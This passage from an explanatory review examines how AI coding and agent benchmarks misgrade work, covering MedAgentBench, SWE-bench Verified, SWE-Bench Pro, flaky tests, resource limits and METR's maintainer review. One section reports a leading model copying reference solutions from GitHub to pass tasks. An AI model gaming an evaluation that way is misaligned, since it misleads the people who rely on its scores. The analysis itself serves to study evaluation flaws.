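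The most serious case was MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the software checks only that the request is in a valid data format. It then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing the record. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the prompt and tool descriptions omit it.

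The grader relies on the same message. It searches the trajectory for the report of success and checks the contents of the request. Of the 150 tasks that require a change, it grades 60 from the trajectory alone. For the other 90, it also reads the current records, but never to check whether they contain the agent's change.

In these MedAgentBench tasks, a correct request, a wrong request and no request at all leave the same records, so the verdict can't depend on the state of the workspace. With a working tool, correct and wrong requests would leave different records, which a check could compare. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, measure how often agents sent the expected request.

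That is still useful evidence that a model can work out what to write. But it doesn't test all of grounding, because the agent can't see the effect of its action. An agent that reads the record back to check its work will find the change missing, but one that trusts the message has no reason to suspect a problem. The benchmark's maintainers could fix this by making the tool write to the records and having the grader read them.

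Even a grader that reads the records can be wrong if a tool changes them when it shouldn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 τ²-bench tasks whose reference solution adds data to a phone line. They inserted a step to suspend the line before the data is added and another to reactivate it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all 1,120 after they repaired the tool. None of the original reference solutions triggers the defect, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong.

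### Unpredictable tests and changing websites

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it can pass one time and fail the next on the same code. Ding and colleagues looked for flakiness in 1,929 saved results on SWE-bench Verified from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They ran the tests on each unchanged edit six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two edits got inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task.

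Verdicts changed more often between the original grading and the reruns. In 23 cases, all six reruns disagreed with the saved verdict:

- Nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the offline reruns couldn't reach.
- Seven followed a change to the benchmark's list of required tests.
- Seven were on a single task, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, and disappeared when they used another machine.

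Rebuilding the images changed another 16 verdicts. The same version of the agent still came first despite these changes, but it led by 13 tasks, and a lead of one or two would have been much less secure.

Agents vary much more from run to run than flaky tests do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores on the same benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used. Most of that variation probably comes from the agents, not from flaky tests, so evaluators also need repeated runs, which a later section covers.

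A single crash made an entire follow-up experiment by Ding and colleagues inconclusive. The reference solution for one task crashed in one of its three runs, and the rules they had set in advance required it to pass every time. They suggest running each reference solution several times beforehand and excluding tasks on which it is unreliable. This makes the results more repeatable, but they then apply only to the remaining tasks.

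Live websites are harder to control because they may change their layout, show different versions to different visitors or block visitors that look automated. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that such variation is a major obstacle for agents with long plans. The variation also breaks graders. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier review that found some OSWorld checks no longer worked because websites had changed. The audit of failed computer-use runs also found web tasks that nobody could complete.

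An evaluator can use simulated sites instead. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has ten of them, with 1,800 tasks. A fixed random seed determines each task's data, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, so if two runs differ, the cause is the agent or its harness. But a good score doesn't show that the agent could handle a redesigned page or a CAPTCHA. A test on live sites can measure that, as long as the evaluator compares agents over the same period, because old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

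### Memory, processor and time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on Google's cloud service, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how strictly each system enforced the recommendations.

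Software that runs containers has two memory settings: the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a momentary spike could end a run. The official leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes. Anthropic then tried six settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
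|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Slightly higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks they couldn't have solved with fewer resources.

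In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing several large data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other agents write the calculation themselves and need far less. A tight limit therefore favors agents that use little memory, while a generous one favors agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a score is hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't say which limit applied.

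The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It replicated the main finding on other Claude models, though the size of the effect varied, and did not rigorously test other companies' models. It recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels are about the same. It also advises skepticism about leads of less than three points unless both agents ran with the same setup. Even a three-point lead is unreliable if one agent had strict limits and the other had none.

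When tasks have a time limit, results depend partly on the speed of the model provider's servers. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although it hasn't measured this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Limiting the number of steps instead would remove the effect of server speed, but it would put agents that look around before acting at a disadvantage.

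Some evaluators leave out the tasks they can't run. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how many of the missing 23 tasks it would have solved.

Repairing a workspace also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what users need to do after an update. If the first number changes, they need to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade saved results, and if the third changes, the old scores still hold.

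### Starting from a clean or a messy workspace

Repeatable tasks usually start in a workspace where every record is correct and nobody has begun the job, but real work often starts with a half-finished document or an outdated calendar entry. ClawForge, a benchmark for command-line agents, builds its tasks around unfinished, outdated or conflicting items. For each run, it copies a base state into a separate folder and adds the items for that task.

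The mess is the same every time, so the task is as repeatable as one with a clean start. Writing the checks takes more work, because the author has to decide which leftovers the agent should keep, which it should replace and which gaps it should fill.

One ClawForge task starts with a software release mostly set up. The next step is on the task board, the meeting is on the calendar, and the review notes exist. The agent must create the missing handoff file and summary email, and it fails if it also adds a second calendar entry. On tasks of this type, the seven models' pass rates ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap largely to whether a model looked at the existing setup before creating anything.

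In another task, the agent has to retire an outdated follow-up for a release in Seattle, create the correct one and add a calendar event. No model passed more than about 17% of tasks of this type. Models often completed only part of a task, for instance by adding the new item but leaving the old one in place. They passed at least 95% of the tasks where they mainly had to recognize that an existing setup was correct and leave it alone.

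Starting an agent in a clean workspace tests whether it can do a job when it can rely on everything it finds. A messy workspace also tests whether the agent notices what is already there and correctly decides what to do about it. ClawForge has no clean versions of its tasks, so a low score could mean that the agent mishandled what was already there or that it would have struggled with the job anyway.

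*DuMateBench* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the model and the harness. It ran five agent systems, all using Opus 4.8, on tasks with increasing numbers of backups, old versions, duplicates and conflicting files. At the highest level of clutter, the systems lost between 1.67 and 20.08 points. Since the model was the same, how well an agent copes with clutter seems to depend heavily on the harness.

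*SWE-Residual* (2026) applies a similar comparison to unfinished work. It gives a coding agent the same request twice, once in the original repository and once in a copy that still contains the code, tests and notes from an earlier attempt. The prompt, harness and budget stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the earlier attempt. If an agent passes reliably in the original repository but not in the copy, the leftover material is the likely cause of the failures.

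## When tests reject correct work

A check can fail correct work on every run, even in a workspace that behaves the same way every time. For example, Microsoft's line about elevators and ice machines would always fail the agent that wrote only "quiet room". The audit of failed computer-use runs found 16 such false negatives among 150 fails. False negatives are especially common in coding benchmarks, because most of these benchmarks take their tests from a fix that a programmer has already written.

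### Tests written for one particular fix

Tests that a programmer writes for one fix can call any function the fix introduced and require the exact wording of its error messages, because only that fix has to pass them. SWE-bench and its successors use these tests to grade every fix, so an agent that can't see them can't know which of the programmer's choices it has to copy.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. One comes from pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of the test files begins by importing that function. The bug report doesn't mention the name.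 If an agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function called `get_annotation`, Python can't load the test file, so none of its tests run and the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

The other example comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the answer x = 0 when p divides a. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because both 0⁵ and 17² leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The programmer's pull request fixed this problem and two others that users had reported separately. The benchmark's instruction contains only the report about the missing zero, but its tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing answer correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

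OpenAI calls the pylint tests *narrow*, because they accept only one way of writing the fix, and the sympy tests *wide*, because they check for work that isn't in the instructions. Both give false negatives, since they fail an agent that did the task as described.

A grader can keep its tests hidden without being unfair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hiding test cases and hiding requirements. If the instruction asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the grader may test it on any valid JSON file the agent has never seen, but must not require it to read YAML, a format the instruction doesn't mention.

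### How many tasks on SWE-bench Verified are affected

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of such tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear instructions and unfair tests, with three reviewers for each task, and kept 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of these tasks, the ones that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI gives percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

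| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** | **16.4%** |

The flawed share of 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are a common reason for such failures. For the full benchmark, the audit supports a figure of about 16%. This is a minimum because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have tests that enforce a detail o3 happened to get right.

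Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to picture competent developers who work in the repository and have read the bug report but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass. The models answered on a four-point scale, and a task was flagged only if both answered that some reasonable fix would fail. On a set of tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with fair tests. These were clear cases, and the method may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

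The method flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of SWE-bench Verified. One of them is about a filter in Django, a web framework. The filter should join ordinary text to a "lazy" string, whose value Django computes only when needed. A hidden test also requires Django to add two lazy integers, which has nothing to do with the filter.

Agents do much worse on the flagged tasks. The top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of them and 88% of the others. Hard tasks were more likely to be flagged, but that doesn't explain the gap, which was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

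### Regrading the rejected fixes

A low pass rate doesn't prove that the rejected fixes were correct. To check whether they were, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed fixes for flagged tasks from the same 30 submissions. Each fix had passed the regression tests but failed the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests, removing only requirements that the bug report left open. The researchers accepted a loosened set of tests if it still rejected the unfixed code and passed both the reference solution and the agents' fixes that had passed before.

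With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed fixes passed. But loosening any test lets more fixes pass, so the researchers also ran a comparison on tasks that neither model had flagged. Claude always refused to loosen those tests when it was allowed to refuse. When the researchers forced it to loosen one requirement, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

The 32-point difference is good evidence that many of the rejected fixes were correct, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 points. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that had flagged the tasks, so the two steps were not fully independent.

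If every fix that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit because some of the fixes may be wrong in the part that the loosened tests no longer check.

### Passing 80% of a benchmark when 30% is broken

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it audited that benchmark too, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 for closer review. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

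- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summed this up as about 30% and retracted its recommendation. It didn't publish a verdict for each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so others can't use the audit to recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

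If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best pass rate on these tasks had already reached 80.3%, so if either count is right, agents must have passed some broken tasks.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers flaws with opposite effects. An over-strict test makes a task harder to pass, while a test that barely checks the feature makes it easier. Investigating agents judged that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had such low-coverage tests, and low coverage was the engineers' most common label on 9.4%. Without these tasks, the share with flaws that block a pass falls to 23.3% by the agents' count or 24.7% by the engineers', which would allow a score of up to 76.7% or 75.3%.

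That is still below 80.3%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with a flaw that should have blocked it, or 36 by the engineers' count. The real number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes the model passed every sound task. A model can pass a task despite a blocking flaw because an over-strict test still accepts correct fixes that happen to match the programmer's choices. An agent can match those choices by luck, by working them out from the repository, or by remembering or looking up the original fix.

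In the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents could look up the reference solution if the harness allowed internet access. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues went through the same 731 tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89. They sorted these 480 tasks by their main defect:

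| Defect | Tasks | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement missing from the instruction | 141 | Too low | The test expects an app's name as "Sample", but the instruction leads agents to return "Sample.app" |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Too low | The instruction describes one type of input and the test supplies another |
| Fault in the grading setup | 247 | Too low | A missing component makes the software skip a test, and the grader counts it as failed |
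| Instruction gives the solution away | 22 | Too high | The instruction tells the agent which block of code to change |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Too high | A new storage feature passes even if its functions do nothing |
| Other | 21 | Unclear | |

These figures count edits, not wrong grades. Most of the 247 repairs to the grading setup limited a test run to the relevant part of a repository or corrected a list of tests, and many of the repaired tasks may already have been producing correct verdicts. The figure of 480 is therefore compatible with OpenAI's much lower count of broken tasks.

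The researchers looked at 27 tasks whose instructions had been repaired by adding a missing requirement, including the one about the app's name. Every model and harness they had tried on the original versions failed 18 of these tasks. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. On the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness solved 99.4%.

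That score suggests that many of the remaining failures on the original benchmark came from the tasks, not the models. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because Opus 5 is a newer model and the new version leaves out 89 tasks. Opus 5 may also have passed some tasks from memory, since the original fixes were public before its training ended.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

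OpenAI's audits relied on reviewers' judgment of whole tasks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used a program to trace individual names, file paths and fixed pieces of text in the tests back to the instruction. On examples set aside for checking, 89.2% of the program's findings were right, and it found 92.9% of the cases it should have.

Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which an agent carries a software project through a series of connected upgrades called milestones. Of the 98 milestones that count towards the score, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path that the instruction didn't state and the agent couldn't infer.

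The number of tests that a missing name breaks depends on how the software loads them. As in the pylint example, a single unknown name can stop a whole group of tests from running, including tests of features that the agent built correctly. Ding looked at these groups, called build units, in 35 published runs. Units that depended on a hidden name or path failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

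The affected units might also have been harder in some other way, so Ding tested the cause by removing one hidden name from the working reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. An agent that did everything else right but missed the name would therefore almost always have failed these units.

These gaps remained despite a search for them. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone, inspected the tests it failed, and added any convention the agent couldn't have inferred. It revised 71% of the milestones at least once, but 70% of the revisions removed leaked details of the reference solution or the tests from the instruction, and only 5% added missing requirements. Some of the removed details may have been names that the tests needed. A trial run would also miss a gap if the agent happened to guess the right name.

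Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged but changed their scores within individual projects. The flawed tests favored agents that reproduced the names the original programmers chose in their code. A benchmark with this flaw can therefore rank agents in roughly the right order while greatly understating how much of the work they can do.

That reassurance may not hold when agents' scores are closer. Aggarwal and Hu found that 28 of 30 submissions would change rank on SWE-bench Verified if every fix that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, an assumption that exaggerates the effect. The estimated gains differed between submissions by as much as 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, which is enough to reorder agents that are only a point or two apart.

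Ding also checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the instructions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, and almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. An evaluator can therefore make a good guess at how serious the problem is from how a benchmark's instructions were written.

### How memorized solutions help

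The code, bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. An agent that remembers the original fix has an advantage even on a fair test, but one that doesn't can still pass by solving the problem. An over-strict test also requires the agent to match details that it may have no way to know except from memory.

An agent that has no memory of the original fixes and fails all 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's first audit could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. If an equally skilled agent remembered enough of the fixes to pass half of those tasks, and both agents solved everything else, it would score 91.8%. It would look like a much better programmer when it only knew more about these particular projects.

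Models can still pass such tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check for the new behavior, so it implemented the parameter.

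A pass like this is a true positive if the code does what the task asked, but it is poor evidence that the model could fix a similar bug in a company's private code, where there is no published solution to remember.

To find out how widespread memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 was given the task and the original fix, and could vary its prompts for up to 15 turns. The three models all reproduced details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini produced the exact pattern from the fix and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word.

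GPT-5 had the answers, so it might have given some of them away. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this, and people then reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how often they use them during normal work. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may still solve the task by reasoning.

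OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about signs of memorization to SWE-Bench Pro scores they published in 2026.

Nobody has yet measured how many passes on over-strict tests come from memory. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details twice, once with only the bug report and once with the repository as well. If a model can supply a detail without the repository, it probably remembered it or guessed correctly, whereas a detail it can supply only with the repository is more likely inferred. Comparing models trained before and after a fix became public would give more evidence.

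### Requirements a programmer could infer

Tests can fairly check some requirements that the task description doesn't state. People write bug reports for readers who know the project, so they leave out what those readers can work out. If every function in a file raises the same type of error on bad input, a programmer who adds another function should follow the pattern, and a test may reasonably check for it. An agent that ignores the pattern has failed at grounding, because the information was in the workspace. A benchmark that spelled out all such conventions would no longer test whether agents can find them.

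Auditors therefore have to decide what an agent could have inferred. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents the repository so they could study the nearby code before calling an instruction underspecified. The human engineers, who started from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, judged 49 more tasks broken than the investigating agents did. Some of that difference may come from how much each group expected the agent being tested to work out.

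Ding counted only names and paths that an agent couldn't infer. Aggarwal and Hu also leave out anything a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error, but their two models never saw the repository. The models may have flagged some details that an agent could work out from the existing code, and missed others that the code makes impossible to guess.

An agent can fail a hidden test by following the behavior of the existing code. One Django task asks the agent to stop a date-entry form from crashing when a user enters an extremely large year. The bug report doesn't specify what the form should return instead. The form already returned other invalid dates as entered, so an agent could reasonably do the same here, but the hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

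If most agents leave out an unstated behavior, that doesn't prove they couldn't have inferred it. *TestJack* (2026) points out that agents may recognize such a requirement and skip it anyway, partly because many harnesses tell them to change as little as possible.

Dan and colleagues used a rule that leaves less to interpretation. If the reference solution adds a behavior and a hidden test checks it, the instruction must state that behavior, but not how to program it. This makes verdicts fairer and easier to defend. It also makes the tasks easier than real work, where programmers often have to decide how to handle cases nobody mentioned. Dan and colleagues left the hidden tests almost unchanged. They dropped a task if its tests depended on how the programmer had written the fix, because explaining that would have given away the solution.

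The alternative is to keep the instruction and loosen the tests, but this can let bad fixes through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 120 previously rejected fixes passed, 96 of them on just five tasks. The researchers read a few fixes for each of these five tasks. On four of them, the fixes handled the case in the bug report but missed a closely related one that the original test was right to check.

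## When tests accept incomplete work

Many tests accept bad fixes even before anyone loosens them. A code change that passes every test can still fall short in three ways. It can mishandle a case that the task covers but no test checks. It can do what the task asked but break something else. Or it can work correctly but be so badly written that the project's maintainers wouldn't want it. Only the first two are false positives, because tests of what code does don't measure how easy it is to maintain. But all three matter to a reader who takes a score as the share of programming jobs an agent can finish.

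### A case that no test tries

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve through a set of points, and the task was to make it cope with missing data. One agent's fix, slightly shortened, began like this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()    # remove missing x values
y = data["y"].dropna()    # remove missing y values
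if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("x and y must have the same number of non-missing values")
```

The code removes missing values from each column separately, when it should remove the whole point if either value is missing. Four invented points show the difference:

| x values | y values | What the agent's code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | Fits the right curve |
| 1, 2, –, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Stops with an error |
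| 1, –, 3, 4 | 2, 4, –, 8 | Pairs the x value 3 with the y value 4, which belong to different points |

The project's test only used points that lacked both values, as in the first row, so the agent passed.

To find gaps in the tests, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more. They ran the new tests on the reference solutions and on agents' changes that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found gaps in the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 changes that had passed, or about 16%.

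They also found that SWE-bench's grader, which determines which tests passed from the text that the test program prints, misread some test names when a test's output ran over two lines. Fixing this overturned 79 passes. Together, the new tests and the fix overturned 169 passes on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. This changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard.

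### Damage outside the tested files

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the programmer changed in the original fix, so it can miss problems elsewhere that the project's other tests would reveal. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on 877 passing changes by three agents. They excluded unreliable tests and failures that concerned only formatting rules. Of the 877 changes, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference solution passed.

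In one of these cases, the task was to make Django save session data in an older format under a certain setting. The agent's code did so and passed. But it failed another test file, which checks Django's existing function for reading that format, apparently because the saving and reading functions no longer matched.

Running every test is an easy improvement, but even the full set doesn't detect some damage. A user of sympy, the mathematics library, reported that creating an ordinary point crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The agent stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points then worked, but sympy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. Of the 22 changes that Wang and colleagues confirmed as wrong in a later sample, half had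 damaged unrelated functions in this way. In a database task, a list of forbidden changes can catch similar damage, but it's much harder to list everything that a code change might break.

### Estimates of how many passes are wrong

Wang and colleagues found the sympy error with PatchDiff, a tool they built to look for errors that existing tests miss. It gives a language model the agent's change and the human fix and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff produced such a test for 260 of the 877 changes, or 29.6%.

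Two fixes can behave differently and both be acceptable, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 changes by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, they couldn't tell from the bug report or the repository which behavior was right. For example, one user of matplotlib, a plotting library, reported a crash when saving a figure to a file. The agent's fix stopped the crash, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and the user hadn't specified whether a reloaded figure should have one.

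Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passes were wrong, based on the 22 certain errors and the failures they had already found with the projects' own tests. Correcting for that would lower the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. If all the undecided changes were wrong too, the share of wrong passes would be about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further than *UTBoost*, which had the same lead author. It used GPT-5 to write tests for each task in two stages. The first stage added tests for lines of code related to the fix that no test ran. In the second, the model wrote subtly faulty versions of the reference solution that still passed the original tests, then added tests to reject those that had not been caught. The second stage increased the average drop in agents' scores from 11.3 to 14.6 points, while the tests for unexecuted lines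 had added only one point to the drop from the model's first attempt.

The table compares the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Passes checked | Share overturned | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| PatchDiff with manual review (estimate) | 877 | 11.0% | 6.4 points |
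| SWE-ABS, without the tasks where its tests were too strict | 11,041 | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The 11,041 passes come from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. With the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed position.

The estimates differ partly because some methods search harder for wrong fixes, and partly because the methods define them differently. The SWE-ABS tests rely heavily on the reference solution, so they can wrongly reject fixes that differ from it. The researchers found and corrected over-strict new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks, but some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The new test uses a password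 that isn't text, such as a number, and rejects 25 changes that don't convert it to text. The human fix does convert it, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords.

At least one in ten of these passes was probably wrong, and perhaps as many as one in five. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an older manual check of 251 changes by a single agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed, also within this range. Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, even though OpenAI's reviewers had listed low coverage as the main flaw in fewer than one in ten of that benchmark's tasks.

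Requiring a concrete counterexample for each alleged error can help avoid tests that are too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had two language models label false positives among passing changes without seeing the reference solution or the tests. A counterexample that confirmed an error became a new test only if the reference solution and every change not labeled as a false positive still passed. This added 493 tests to 143 tasks. However, when two people each reviewed 15 of the alleged false positives, one agreed that the change was wrong in 10 cases and the other in 12.

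### What maintainers would accept

Tests can't show whether a project would want to keep the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore asked *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written changes. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

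The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would for a real review. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents weren't instructed to write any. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions. They also gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable.

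Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, counting any change that failed the tests as rejected. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

Acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points lower than pass rates on the benchmark's tests, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that, even allowing for maintainers' inconsistency, they would reject roughly half of the passing changes.

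The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human-written fixes, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so some of that variation may come from those reviewers' individual standards.

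The difference is large when METR expresses it as a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Why they rejected changes that passed

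The maintainers' reasons match the three ways a passing change can fall short. Some changes didn't fix the problem properly, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had basic functional faults. Claude Opus 4's overall acceptance rate was hardly any better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its unsuccessful changes now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

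A benchmark that reports only whether tests pass would miss some of this progress and exaggerate the rest. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but it considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error.

METR does not present the results as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The study covered one benchmark and one harness, and newer models may do better. The reviewers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human fixes.

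### Why METR found so few false negatives

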